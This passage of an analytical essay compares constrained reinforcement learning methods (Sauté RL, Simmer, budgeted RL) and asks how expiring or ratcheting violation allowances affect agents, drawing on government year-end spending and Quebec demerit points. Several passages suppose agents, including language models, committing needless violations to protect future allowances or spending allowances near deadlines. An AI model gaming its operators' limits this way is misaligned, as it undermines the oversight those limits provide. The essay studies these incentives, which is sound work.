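CPO and the Lagrangian method work with an average limit, while Sauté RL works with a stricter per-episode limit, so comparing them doesn't show that seeing the balance made the agent more careful. Another example from Chen and colleagues shows how much the type of limit can matter. One action always uses 0.5 units of the agent's allowance and earns 0.5. A riskier one uses 0 or 1 units with equal probability, and earns 0.8 if the agent is still within its limit. If the limit of 0.5 units applies on average, the agent should always take the riskier action. If it applies to each episode, the riskier action exceeds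 the limit half the time and earns only 0.4 on average, so the agent should choose the other one. Under either limit, the best action is the same whether or not the agent can see its balance.

On Point Goal, the average limit probably had no effect. The unconstrained agent averaged 16.18, already below the limit of 20, so CPO and the Lagrangian method did not need to reduce it. Sootla and colleagues had chosen the limit to roughly match what the unconstrained agent incurred.

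The distribution of costs also helps explain why Sauté RL used less than 1% of its allowance there. The agent without a limit had an average cost of 16.18 and a 90th percentile of 52. These figures fit a pattern in which the robot crosses the hazard in about three episodes in ten, at a cost of around 52 each time, and avoids it in the rest. A crossing that costs 52 exceeds the allowance of 20, so the robot has to go round the hazard, and then it has little use for the 20 units. An allowance may go almost unused because the violations worth committing are too large for it.

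The last row of the table is the most useful for separating the two explanations. The agent in that row couldn't see its balance, but it had a limit on the average cost of its worst 1% of episodes, which is close to a limit on every episode. Its average cost was 0.93 on Point Goal and 1.02 on a version with a car-like robot, compared with 0.22 for Sauté RL. Most of the drop from around 18 therefore came from the type of limit. Seeing the balance may have helped with the rare bad episodes, since the agent that couldn't see it still had a 99th percentile cost of 33. On Reacher, the method with the limit on the worst 1% failed, so it can't serve as a comparison there.

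### A visible balance under an average limit

In theory, an agent with an average limit doesn't need to know its balance. Once the limit has been converted into a penalty of λ per violation, the next violation carries the same penalty however many the agent has already committed in this run, so past violations don't affect what it should do now. In the two-step example, an agent that can't see its balance could toss a coin between the safe and the risky action. Its average cost would be 0.25 from the first step and 0.25 from the second, which meets an average limit of 0.5. It would earn 0.75, the same as the agent that sees its balance.

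Sootla and colleagues nevertheless argue, in their paper on Simmer, a method for safe exploration, that seeing the remaining allowance is often crucial under average limits too. They trained agents on the pendulum swing-up with a Lagrangian method, using the same settings whether or not the agents could see their allowance. They report that the agents that could see it hardly ever exceeded the limit on average during training, while those that couldn't struggled to settle on a policy. The results come from three training runs, and they acknowledge that better tuning would have helped the agents that couldn't see their allowance. They found a similar benefit with a more advanced Lagrangian method, on a task where a large hazard lies in front of the robot's goal.

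Their explanation is that an agent without the balance learns only after an episode that it has gone over the limit, while an agent with the balance gets information about this at every step. This is compatible with the price argument, because two agents could have equally good policies available and one could still find its policy faster and with fewer mistakes.

Showing agents their remaining allowance brought their use closer to the limit both on the double pendulum and in the Simmer experiments. On the double pendulum, the agent that couldn't see its allowance couldn't see the penalty coming either, so it stayed far below the limit, and showing the allowance increased violations. In the Simmer experiments, showing it reduced violations because the agents without it kept exceeding the limit.

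After longer training on harder tasks, the difference almost disappears. Sootla and colleagues trained agents on six robot tasks with an average limit of 25. One group saw its remaining allowance and trained under a limit that rose over time, while the other group had neither.

| Task | Utilization with balance and rising limit | Utilization with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal | 99% | 102% |
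| Point robot, Button | 97% | 96% |
| Point robot, Push | 104% | 94% |
| Car robot, Goal | 101% | 91% |
| Car robot, Button | 104% | 100% |
| Car robot, Push | 70% | 78% |

Agents that could see their remaining balance used an average of 96% of their allowance across the six tasks, and those that couldn't used 93%. The difference is well within the variation recorded at the end of training. Both groups finished close to the limit on most tasks, as expected from complementary slackness wherever another violation would still increase reward.

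### Balances that do more than count down

Under an average limit, an agent that simply subtracts its past costs can get stuck. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, address this with a method that learns from recorded data. The method estimates the lowest total cost that could follow each action and rules out the action if that cost exceeds the balance.

Suppose a robot has an allowance of 5 left and considers turning into a side street. The turn itself uses none of it. From there, the route that uses the least allowance is equally likely to need 2 or 6. The average is 4, which is within the allowance, so the robot turns. If the route then needs 6, a robot that only subtracts what it has used still has 5 left but no permitted action. Brahmanage and Kumar show that exact counting keeps an agent safe when the outcomes of its actions are certain, but does not guarantee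 safety when they depend on chance.

Their solution is to carry forward only the spare part of the balance. The robot had 5 and expected to need 4, so it had 1 to spare. Its new balance is this 1 plus the least it can now expect to need, which is 2 after good luck and 6 after bad luck. The new balance is therefore 3 or 7, which still averages 5. They proved that an agent following this rule keeps its average use of the allowance within the limit, although single runs can exceed it.

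With the adjusted balance, the agent still sees a number that limits its violations, but good luck also no longer gives it extra ones to commit. With exact counting, the robot that found a route that needs only 2 units would have 5 available, so it could use the other 3 on shortcuts. The adjusted balance leaves it only 1 unit to spare, the same as after bad luck.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses a running total for tasks that continue indefinitely. The total starts at zero, rises when the agent violates the constraint and falls when the agent does better than the constraint requires. A violation that leaves the total below zero has no penalty. Once the total is above zero, each further violation has a larger penalty than the last, up to a maximum. With one convenient choice of constants, raising the total from 0 to 1 reduces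 reward by 1, raising it from 4 to 5 reduces reward by 9, and each unit after that reduces reward by 10.

The agent gets the same amounts back when it brings the account down again. These refunds cancel the earlier penalties, so the total penalty depends only on the account's final level. The agent gains nothing from credit left over at the end. Just above the limit, this rule penalizes the agent far less than Sauté RL, whose ideal penalty for even the smallest overspend is infinite. Below the limit, the agent's only reason to keep its violations down under either method is to save credit for later.

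Yu and colleagues proved that the reward lost during learning and the total excess violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The excess per step therefore shrinks towards zero as the task continues. The result covers only violation above the limit, so an agent could satisfy it while using its whole allowance for as long as it runs.

### Changing the stated allowance after training

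If an agent's behavior depends on the number it sees, the behavior should change when the number does. Sootla and colleagues tested this with Sauté RL by training agents with an allowance of 60, then giving them 40 or 80 without further training. These agents did about as well as agents trained with 40 or 80 from the start, although some runs went over the limit. Agents trained with allowances drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to the limit more reliably.

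The result for 80 is more surprising. An agent trained with 60 passes through lower balances as it uses up its allowance, so a balance of 40 is familiar to it, but it has never had a balance above 60. It still performed about as well as an agent trained with 80, which suggests it had learned a general relation between its balance and how freely it could act, at least over this range.

Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, designed their method to make the allowance adjustable. They build on the budgeted Markov decision process, a version of the CMDP in which the allowance is an input that the operator can change at any time. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and the allowance for the next step. During training, it starts from allowances drawn at random from the whole range, so that it experiences both cautious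 and risky behavior.

The method requires the agent first to keep its expected cost within the allowance, then to earn as much reward as possible, and then to choose the lowest-cost policy among those that earn the same reward. This last rule stops the agent from using its allowance on violations that gain nothing, which a plain CMDP permits, but it still allows violations for a tiny gain.

The agent aims to use its whole allowance unless its most rewarding option has an expected violation below that allowance. Suppose the allowance is 0.2, and the agent can choose between an action with an expected violation of 0.1 and a more rewarding one with an expected violation of 0.5. It takes the riskier action a quarter of the time, which brings its overall expected violation to 0.2.

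Carrara and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation. The car travels on a two-lane road behind slow vehicles, with oncoming traffic in the other lane. It earns reward for speed, and the allowance is the share of time it may spend in the oncoming lane. With an allowance of 1, the car immediately moved into the oncoming lane and drove as fast as it could, swerving to avoid traffic. With an allowance of 0.2, it sometimes overtook and quickly returned to its own lane. With an allowance of 0, it stayed behind the slow vehicles.

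With an allowance of 0, the average cost was still about 0.1, so the car spent some time in the wrong lane when it had no permission to. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to errors in the agent's estimates of its future costs. An agent can respond strongly to the stated allowance and still get the amount wrong. Utilization isn't defined for an allowance of zero, and the researchers report the costs at other allowances only in plots.

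They also tested a dialogue system that fills in a form by asking the user questions. It can ask the user to speak, which risks a recognition error, or to type on a keypad, which may annoy the user into hanging up. A hang-up counts as a violation, and average violations stayed within every allowance they tested. In a sample dialogue with an allowance of 0, the system never asked for the keypad and ran out of turns before completing the form. In another with an allowance of 0.5, it asked for the keypad when it was unsure of an answer, and the user eventually hung up. Both conversations failed, but the system's choices differed in line with the allowance.

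Brahmanage and Kumar ran a broader comparison of five methods that accept different limits after training. The five include their own method, BCRL, and the Constrained Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded episodes and takes a desired reward and a permitted cost as inputs. They tested each method on 38 tasks at three limits per task, with three training runs. The table gives the average cost as a share of the limit.

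| Method | SafetyGym, 21 tasks | BulletGym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 57% | 67% | 81% |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 106% | 104% | 80% |
| CAPS | 76% | 86% | 54% |
| CCAC | 318% | 107% | 7% |
| LSPC | 110% | 101% | 124% |

Methods given the same limit used very different shares of it. The Constrained Decision Transformer came close to the limit on two of the three sets. This is expected, because the model learns which actions went with which total cost, so the permitted cost partly serves as a description of the episode it should produce. BCRL left more of the limit unused, and Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that its rule for uncertain outcomes may be stricter than the limit requires. BCRL also earned less reward than the Transformer on SafetyGym and BulletGym, but considerably more on MetaDrive. CCAC used only 7% of the limit on MetaDrive, but its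 reward there was slightly below zero, so the low figure does not indicate restraint.

These averages don't show that the agents adjusted to the allowance they were shown. A policy that ignored it and always incurred a cost of 20 would have a utilization of 200%, 100% and 50% at limits of 10, 20 and 40. Its average would be 117%, close to several figures in the table. Ruling this out would require knowing the cost at each limit.

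The clearest example of how little utilization can have to do with reward is the task in which a simulated cheetah runs under a speed limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer used 1% of its allowance, while BCRL used 62%, CAPS 77%, CCAC 94% and LSPC 100%. Yet on a scale where the Transformer's reward was 1.00, the other four scored between 0.93 and 0.97. Their agents may have learned unnecessary speeding from the recorded episodes, or they may have learned to use the stated allowance as a guide to how much to speed. Varying the allowance would help distinguish these explanations.

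## Allowances that expire or are cut if unused

An allowance usually covers a fixed period, and the rules for what is left at the end can give an agent two reasons to use it up. If the balance expires, unused violations become worthless to the agent. If the person who sets the limit takes a low count as a sign that the agent needed less, the next allowance will be smaller. People call both "use it or lose it", but the first incentive works within a single period and the second only across periods.

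### One violation and three chances

Suppose an agent may commit one violation in a period that offers three chances to do so. The gain from each chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The agent learns the gain only when the chance arrives, and it can't go back to a chance it has passed up.

Dynamic programming finds the best rule by working backward from the last chance. At that point an unused violation is about to become worthless, so the agent should accept any gain above 0, and on average it will get 5. At the second chance it should accept only a gain above 5, because it can expect that much by waiting. Half the time the gain is above 5 and averages 7.5, and the other half the agent waits and expects 5. A violation still unused before the second chance is therefore worth 6.25 on average, so at the first chance the agent should accept only a gain above 6.25.

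If waiting is worth v, the same calculation gives the value of having the violation one chance earlier:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X, v)] = 5 + \frac{v^2}{20}$$

X is the gain on offer. Starting from v = 0, the formula gives 5, then 6.25, then 6.95. The last value is the agent's expected gain over the whole period.

This agent always uses its violation, but the later it does so, the less it gains on average. The average gain is 8.1 at the first chance, 7.5 at the second, and 5 at the last. In about 3% of periods, the agent violates for a gain of less than 1.

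If an unused violation is worth 4 to the agent after the period ends, the last threshold rises from 0 to 4, the second to 5 + 16/20 = 5.8, and the first to 6.68. Carry-over could give an unused violation about this value. If the next period also had three chances and one violation, a second violation would add 5 to the agent's expected gain there, and an agent that discounts later gains by a fifth would value it at 4.

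| What happens to an unused violation | Threshold, first chance | Second chance | Last chance | Periods in which the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It expires | 6.25 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| It is worth 4 afterwards | 6.68 | 5.8 | 4 | 84% |
| It expires, but the agent can't tell how many chances are left | 4.55 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 91% |

The agent in the last row knows that it has one violation but not how far through the period it is, so it has to apply the same threshold every time. Showing it the time left would raise its use of the allowance from 91% to 100% and its expected gain from 6.59 to 6.95. That adds less than 4 per extra violation, compared with an average of about 7.3 per violation before. Showing the time left on an expiring allowance can therefore encourage low-value violations even if the agent already knows its balance.

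The agent in the second row holds back in 16% of periods, but this may not reduce its total violations. If the 4 comes from carry-over, the agent will probably commit the violation later, when the gain is larger. If the 4 is a bonus for a clean record, the violation never happens.

At professional tennis tournaments with electronic review, a player could typically make three unsuccessful challenges to line calls in each set, and unused challenges expired when the set ended. (Many tournaments have since replaced line judges with automatic calls.) By the reasoning above, a player with three challenges left near the end of a set should question a call even with a slim chance of being right, but should do so in the first game only if the point matters a great deal. These late challenges do little harm, since even a hopeless one delays play by only a few seconds.

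A trained agent can learn the same kind of last-minute behavior if it knows how much time is left. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argued in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that an agent with a fixed time limit should observe the time remaining. One of their agents, a simulated one-legged hopping robot rewarded for moving forward, learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended, when a fall could no longer reduce its reward. Sun and colleagues' agents observe both the steps left and their balance, which is all the information that the agent in the first row of the table needs.

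### The last week of the fiscal year

Most of the evidence on expiry comes from government spending. Government budgets limit resources rather than violations, but they create the same kind of incentive to use up an expiring balance. Most US federal agencies have to commit their discretionary money by September 30 or return it to the Treasury, so an agency with money left on September 29 gives up nothing by buying something of little use.

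Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week in the rest of the year. *Use it or lose it* (American Economic Association, 2017), a short account of the article, reports that 8.7% of the year's spending came in the last week and 16.5% in the last month. If spending were even, the last week would account for about 2% and the last month for about 8%.

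Liebman and Mahoney also looked at quality, since a spike in spending doesn't prove that the money was badly spent. They used a government database that rates large information technology projects. Of the projects that began in the last week of the year, 25.79% had one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3.04% of those from the rest of the year, according to the American Economic Association. The working-paper version, Liebman and Mahoney (2013), covered $130 billion of such projects and estimated that year-end projects were between 2.2 and 5.6 times more likely to score below the middle of the scale. Agencies also awarded slightly more contracts without competition, or with a single bidder, at the end of the year.

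A 1992 law lets the Department of Justice keep unused funds by moving them into an account that pays for computer systems, among other things. The department's technology spending showed no year-end spike and no drop in quality, but its other spending rose at the end of the year. Fichtner and Michel (2016), in *Curbing the Surge in Year-End Federal Government Spending*, note that across all its contracts the department spent 17.9% of the annual total in the final month. Because the same organization treated the two kinds of money differently, this is better evidence for the effect of expiry than a comparison between departments would be. Liebman and Mahoney themselves warn, however, that the finding comes from one department with a small number of technology contracts.

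They also built a model of an agency's spending over the year and fitted it to the data. In the 2013 version, letting agencies carry unused money into the next year raised welfare in the model by up to 13%, and more limited forms of carry-over achieved much of that gain. Nobody measured the gain in an agency that changed its rules.

### Why agencies wait

Expiry explains why an agency spends everything by September 30. It doesn't explain why so much of the spending comes at the end, because an agency could also use up its budget by spending evenly, as Eichenauer (2016) points out in *December fever in public finance*.

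In Liebman and Mahoney's model, agencies wait to spend because they don't know what they will need. An agency that might have to pay for emergency repairs in the second half of the year puts some money aside in the first half, because it can't overspend. It spends this reserve on repairs if the emergency happens, and otherwise has to find something else to buy before the money expires. Spending is high late in the year either way, but without an emergency the agency buys in a hurry, and Liebman and Mahoney assume that each extra dollar achieves less when an agency spends a lot at once. The reserve serves the same purpose as the high early thresholds in the three-chance example, in which the agent refuses moderate gains in case a better one turns up.

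The model implies that agencies with less predictable needs should have bigger spikes. *Putting It Off for Later* (Baumann, 2019) offers evidence against this from the United Kingdom. According to Baumann's online summary of the paper, the Northern Ireland government departments with the most predictable needs had the largest spikes. Baumann also objects that the American model needs an implausible amount of uncertainty. According to Eichenauer, the assumed forecasting error is more than ten times that of professional forecasters predicting quantities such as unemployment, although risk-averse agencies would hold reserves at lower levels of uncertainty.

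Baumann's alternative explanation is that officials put off spending because spending money well takes effort, then hurry at the end of the year because their managers judge them partly on whether they used their budget. In an earlier version of the work, Baumann reports that capital spending in the final month of the year was 1.91 times the monthly average in the UK and 3.06 times in Northern Ireland.

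If procrastination is the cause, carry-over won't help much. For that case, Baumann proposes a charge on spending that rises through the year. With a 20% charge in the second half, a department with £120 could buy £120 worth of goods before the midpoint but only £100 worth after it. In a model fitted to Northern Ireland's spending, a charge of this kind raised the value of what departments bought by more than 10% in every variant Baumann tried.

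The same charge would help much less with a violation allowance. In the three-chance example, a charge of 4 on the last chance alone raises the last threshold from 0 to 4, but it lowers the second from 5 to 1.8 because waiting is now worth less. The agent violates sooner and still uses its violation in 96% of periods. Earlier use suits a treasury that wants departments to buy earlier, but earlier violations usually have no advantage. Making an unused violation worth 4 raises all three thresholds.

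Eichenauer favors a third explanation, that some bureaucracies plan badly. She studied contributions by 27 wealthy countries to World Bank funds between 2002 and 2013. Their fiscal years end on different dates, which helps separate the effect of the deadline from that of the season. Spending rose at the end of the fiscal year whether she measured it by day, month or quarter, and it rose much less in countries with more effective bureaucracies. She found no conclusive support for precautionary saving or procrastination.

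Her data also show how a donor agency can get around an expiry date. A payment into a World Bank trust fund counts as spent in the donor's accounts, but the fund may pay it out years later. The donor has in effect carried the money over, so this kind of late spending may not be wasteful. A donor can also report 100% utilization while some of the money is still unused.

Sellers can also exploit a deadline if they know when a buyer's money expires. Klymak and Baumann (2022), in *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year*, analyzed 10.79 million Ukrainian government purchases from 2017 to 2021. Total spending in December, the last month of the fiscal year, was 34% above the monthly average. Competitive tenders attracted about three bidders each that month, down from more than four in January, and Klymak and Baumann estimate that suppliers' margins on the less competitive tenders were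 around 7.5% higher than earlier in the year.

### What carry-over has achieved

Unlike some other researchers, Fichtner and Albanese (2018) did not find that late spending is worse. In *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste*, they looked at 208 US technology projects from fiscal years 2014 to 2017. The 57 that began in the last month of the fiscal year had an average rating of 4.11 out of 5, slightly better than the 3.90 for the others. Timing had almost no relation to delays or cost overruns.

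This is weaker evidence than it seems against Liebman and Mahoney, who studied 686 projects and examined the last week of the fiscal year. If agencies buy badly only in the final days, averaging over a whole month could hide it. The ratings are also a poor measure for both studies, because each agency's own chief information officer supplies them. When Congress's audit office checked 25 Defense Department programs in 2016, it found that the official ratings understated the risk of 19. Still, the later result makes it harder to assume that year-end waste occurs in all agencies and years. Robert Behn of Harvard has argued that the surge in spending may be good for society, and some managers have good reason to wait until they know what the year will require.

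The evidence on carry-over is mixed too. The longest record is from Britain, where departments could carry over nothing until 1998, then everything, and later a restricted amount. According to the summary of Baumann's *Putting it off for later*, the year-end spike persisted under all three systems. Fichtner and Michel describe a Canadian reform that let departments carry over 5% of their operating budgets. An audit found that year-end spending stayed high, but that officials had planned it in advance rather than rushing to use up money. A spike can therefore persist after a reform has removed the waste, so the British record doesn't show that carry-over failed to improve what departments bought.

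In Oklahoma, where agencies may keep unspent money for up to sixteen and a half months, 72.5% of the officials in one survey thought the rule reduced wasteful spending, but this is weak evidence because the officials benefit from the rule. Eichenauer summarizes a study of Swedish municipalities by Dietrichson and Ellegård, which found larger surpluses where units could carry money over and where managers were more likely to lose their jobs over a deficit. That suggests carry-over can lower total spending rather than just delay it, although the threat of dismissal is a separate incentive.

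Carry-over can also let unused allowances build up too far. A 2008 Senate subcommittee study found that the Justice Department had accumulated more than $2.1 billion in unused balances while Congress kept increasing its budget. A former finance official from Ventura, California, warned that carry-over schemes reward agencies for requesting too much. Similarly, an agent that carries over its unused violation allowance could accumulate enough during a long quiet period to commit many violations at once.

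Even an unlimited right to carry money over won't encourage saving if someone else takes the money. Liebman and Mahoney note that a balance has to stay with the office that saved it, or each office will still spend everything it has. They also suggest that Congress commit not to take the balances or reduce later budgets because of them (Chicago Booth Review, 2013). Without those commitments, agencies would probably refuse to save.

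### When low use shrinks the next allowance

Many officials fear that if they don't spend their whole budget, the next one will be smaller. Fred Thompson of Willamette University calls this an urban legend, at least for the US government, because agencies prepare next year's budget proposals before anyone knows this year's final spending. But Congress often finishes its budgets late, so it could still cut an agency's budget in response to unspent money. An agency that expects a cut may also rush to spend even if no cut would have come.

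Economists first studied this kind of incentive with output targets. In the Soviet Union, a factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher one for later years, which gave its manager a reason to hold production back, as Bhaskar (2014) explains. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, turned this into a model of an enterprise that weighs a reward now against harder targets later. The basic rule, as *Monitoring Mechanisms and Budget Variances* (2025) gives it, is:

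$$Q_t = b\,y_{t-1} + (1-b)\,Q_{t-1} + a$$

Q_t is this period's target, y_{t−1} is what the enterprise produced last period, b is the weight on that output, and a is an increase that doesn't depend on last period's output.

Suppose b is one half, a is zero and the target is 100. The manager's pay rises by a fixed bonus for every unit above the target and falls by the same amount for every unit below it. Producing 110 for one year earns the bonus on ten units but raises the next target to 105. If output then returns to 100, the following targets are 102.5, 101.25 and so on. The manager misses the target by 5 units, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the deductions eventually cancel the bonus on the ten extra units. The manager gains only because the bonus is paid before the deductions are made, and at a discount rate of 10% a year that gain is worth one sixth of the bonus.

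With a violation allowance, the allowance takes the place of the factory's target and the number of violations takes the place of its output. Good performance means few violations, and a stricter standard means a smaller allowance. An agent might start with an allowance of 10 violations a year and, in a quiet year, have only eight that would gain it anything. If it stops at eight, the next year's allowance is nine. It then uses all nine, and the allowance stays there, because an agent that never exceeds its limit can't show that it could use more. This cut is permanent, whereas the higher output targets in the factory example gradually fade.

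If an extra violation in a normal year is worth 2 to the agent, losing one a year makes it 20 worse off in today's terms at the same discount rate. It would therefore commit the two pointless violations even if each made it up to 10 worse off now. An agent that faces only expiry loses nothing by leaving allowance unused, so it stops when the gain reaches zero. An experimenter could tell the two incentives apart by waiting until near the end of a period and then offering the agent violations that bring it a small loss. No gain is ever negative in the three-chance example, so an agent there that also expected a cut would behave exactly like the one in the first row of the table.

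*Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances* (Lee and Plummer, 2007) studied 1,034 Texas school districts from 1995 to 2002 and found that a district's budget rose more after it overspent than it fell after it underspent by the same amount. The difference was greatest for spending outside the classroom, and larger where voters had less influence or the district faced less competition. An operator who adjusted violation allowances this way would be teaching agents to exceed them.

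*Monitoring Mechanisms and Budget Variances* finds a similar imbalance in the 50 largest US cities. When a city's revenue came in 1% above budget, the next revenue budget rose by 0.59%, but a 1% shortfall lowered it by only 0.21%. The result shows how officials revise revenue forecasts, and is weak evidence of whether departments spend to protect their funding.

A target that follows past performance doesn't necessarily discourage people either. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) show that the usual statistical tests can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists. In their surveys of managers, good results made the next target seem easier to reach, the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts. Senior managers have careers and reputations at stake as well as this year's bonus, and their superiors may consider more than last year's figure when setting targets. An automatic formula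 allows no such discretion, so the ratchet effect might be stronger for a software agent that plans ahead.

### Loosening the limit after safe behavior

Some training methods raise the allowance over time instead of cutting it. Simmer, by Sootla and colleagues, shows the agent its remaining balance and starts with a strict allowance, then relaxes it towards the final one. This is meant to help the agent learn, not to reward restraint. In their experiments, stricter allowances usually led to smaller bursts of violation early in training, perhaps because the agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. It can then explore more freely with less risk.

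They tried two ways to set the pace. One uses a standard tool from control engineering. The designer sets a rising series of reference allowances, and after each round of training the program compares the agent's violation cost with the current reference. It raises the working allowance if the cost is below the reference and lowers it if the cost is above. The size of the change depends on the latest gap and the sum of recent gaps, up to a maximum step.

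The other method uses a second, simpler learning program that chooses whether to raise, keep or lower the allowance. After a very safe round, it scores 2 for raising the allowance, 1 for keeping it and −1 for lowering it. After a clearly unsafe round, it scores 2 for lowering the allowance and −1 for anything else. If the amount of violation is close to the allowance, it scores 1 for either raising or keeping it.

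Sootla and colleagues tested both methods on a pendulum swing-up task with a per-episode limit. After an initial burst of episodes over the limit, which neither method could prevent, both kept the number of such episodes low and did better than training with a fixed allowance. The version with the planned references performed better, but it also had more information, since its designer had to choose when the allowance should rise. The gradual approach needs more training data because the agent has to learn a series of policies before the final one.

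Under this rule, an agent that planned across rounds would have an incentive to keep its violations low now so that it could earn a larger allowance and use it later. The ratchet creates the opposite incentive, because low use now means a smaller allowance later. An operator who watched only the early rounds would see few violations under this rule and needless ones under the ratchet. Neither observation would show how the agent would act if its violation count had no effect on its future allowance.

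Simmer's agents have no reason to plan in this way. Training adjusts the policy to earn more reward within the current round's episodes, and a larger allowance in the next round adds nothing to that reward. The designer also chose the final allowance at the start, so an agent that holds back can reach it sooner but can't raise it.

### Which agents have these incentives

Suppose the courier robot trains in one-day episodes and gets a new allowance every morning. Its reward for the day doesn't count anything that happens tomorrow. The allowance therefore expires at the end of each episode, even if the company never thought of it as expiring. A courier that can tell how many deliveries remain then has an incentive to use violations for smaller and smaller savings as the day runs out.

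Letting the courier carry unused crossings into the next day wouldn't change this, because the benefit would come in a later episode, which doesn't count toward today's reward. Paying the courier for unused crossings at the end of the day would change it. If the company instead halved tomorrow's allowance after every quiet day, a courier trained on separate days would still have no reason to make extra crossings today.

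The courier robot could learn to protect its allowance if a training episode lasted thirty days and each day's limit depended on the previous day's count. An otherwise pointless crossing on day 3 would then help by making shortcuts possible on days 4 to 30, and training could reinforce it without the robot understanding why it worked. Learning this would probably take many episodes, since the benefit comes long after the crossing. The incentive would disappear on day 30, because no later allowance would count.

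An agent that keeps notes from one day to the next could work out that leaving its allowance unused leads to cuts. It would act on this only if its goals extended to later days, either because training had rewarded long-term results or because a user had given it a goal that runs for weeks. A language model might also learn to spend its allowance by imitation. Its training text probably includes complaints about departments that spend what is left of their budgets just before the fiscal year ends, so it might use up a large balance near a deadline without ever having lost an allowance itself.

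## How people behave when they know how much rule-breaking is tolerated

A government department's rush to spend its budget before the fiscal year ends is only indirect evidence of how people treat permission to break a rule, because the government wants the department to spend the money. Drivers with penalty points and parents who collect their children late provide more direct evidence.

The earlier example of an agent with three chances, each offering a gain between 0 and 10, suggests that agents will violate more often when they have more violations left. At the first chance, an agent with three violations left can use every chance, so it should accept any gain above 0, which means violating every time. With two left, violating now lowers its expected gain from the later chances from 10 to 6.25, so it should accept only a gain above 3.75, which it will get 62.5% of the time. With one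 left, it should accept only a gain above 6.25, which it will get 37.5% of the time.

Knowing how many violations they have left makes people more careful when few remain, but lets them be less careful when many remain. The effect on the total number of violations therefore depends on how many people are in each position and how strongly they react.

### Penalty points in Quebec

In Quebec, each conviction for a traffic offense adds points to the driver's record, and the points expire after two years. A driver who reaches 15 points (12 before 1990) loses their license and must pass a new exam to get it back. The average offense carries 2.4 points, so a driver reaches the limit after about six offenses in two years. Most offenses are speeding or failing to stop at a light or sign, which saves the driver a little time. Each offense also carries a fine, which averaged about $130 in the period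 studied.

Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2009), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, model a driver who weighs the effort of driving carefully against the loss from one more offense. In the simplest version, each offense adds one point and points never expire:

$$\text{loss from one more offense} = f + (u_n - u_{n+1})$$

Here f is the average fine, and u_n is the value to the driver of all future driving with n points on record. The part in brackets works like a shadow price. Pinquet and colleagues proved that it grows with n, so drivers who know their balance should take more care with every point they add. If drivers discount the future at 3% a year, the estimate for those past seven points is $120 to $195, roughly the size of the fine. At 6%, it falls to around $50.

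The prediction is hard to test because most people with many points are bad drivers. But if points had no effect on behavior, the rate of new offenses would keep rising with the number of points up to the limit, so any fall in the rate is a sign of caution. Pinquet and colleagues followed about 41,000 license holders from 1985 to 1992 and adjusted for age, sex, place of residence and other characteristics. Drivers with seven points were convicted of new offenses at 2.65 times the rate of drivers with none. At nine points, the rate was 19% lower than at seven. Since the drivers with nine points were probably worse drivers to begin with, caution must have lowered their rate by more than 19%.

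The accident figures are less encouraging, because accident risk kept rising until drivers reached ten points. Pinquet and colleagues couldn't separate accidents by fault, which may hide an improvement. They also suggest that drivers near the limit might protect their balance by watching for radar, without driving any more safely.

### When points expire

Chandler (2012), in *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*, compared drivers who had the same number of points but differed in whether three of those points were about to expire. Chandler used the records of almost 3 million Quebec drivers to see who committed an offense in the two months after the expiry.

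Among drivers who started with 10 demerit points, 12.2% of those who had just had three points removed committed an offense, compared with 8.1% of the rest. Among those who started with 14, the figures were 10.7% and 5.9%. Drivers who regained three points of allowance were therefore about 50% more likely to offend if they started with 10 points, and about 80% more likely if they started with 14. Chandler found no such increase among drivers with fewer than nine points.

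The drivers whose points expired were also more likely to offend in the two months before the expiry, and the increase was about as large as the one afterwards. Chandler interprets this as drivers anticipating the expiry. Quebec counts points from the date of conviction, and drivers whose new offense would cost them their license take three to four months longer to be convicted. A driver with 14 points can therefore speed, delay the case, and wait for old points to expire.

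A lasting difference between the two groups would produce the same pattern. Someone whose points expire in April was convicted in April two years earlier, and may drive more in spring. Chandler responds that such a difference should also appear among drivers with few points, but it doesn't.

Chandler left out every driver who lost a license between 2006 and 2010, which may also exaggerate the difference at 14 points. A driver who stayed at 14 could lose the license through one new offense and drop out of the data, while a driver who had just gone down to 11 usually wouldn't. This should matter less at 10 points, where one ordinary offense doesn't reach the limit in either group.

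### What the drivers knew

Quebec's public insurer, which manages licenses, writes to drivers once they have about seven demerit points. It sends no notice when points expire, so if the drivers who relaxed did so because their points had expired, they must have kept track themselves.

The letter makes it hard to tell why drivers become cautious only at around nine points. Chandler suggests that drivers with three points may be indifferent because the limit is far away, or may not know their total. An insurer could test these explanations by sending the letter to a random half of drivers with three points. If those drivers then offended more than the rest, it would probably be because they knew they had many points left.

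A reform in 1992 is some evidence that drivers didn't follow their point balance closely. The insurer began to base part of the premium on the points collected over the previous two years: $50 for up to three points, $100 for four to seven, and more above that. Just before renewal, another offense would raise the expected premium of a driver with two points by $47.65, because almost any offense would put that driver above three points. For a driver with four points, the expected increase was only $3.43. Drivers who knew the scale and their place on it should have been less careful at four points than at two.

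Pinquet and colleagues found no significant pattern of this kind, and suggest that drivers' limited knowledge could explain it. Yet offenses fell by about 15% after the reform. There was no comparison group outside the scheme, so something else may have contributed to the drop, but drivers seem to have responded to the higher penalty in general without working out the consequences of their next point.

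Caution near the limit also could not have reduced total offenses much, because only 1.4% of the drivers in the sample had more than seven points. These drivers offended at a higher rate, but they would still account for only about 3% of offenses, by a rough calculation from the risks that Pinquet and colleagues report. The fine and the premium, by contrast, applied to all drivers.

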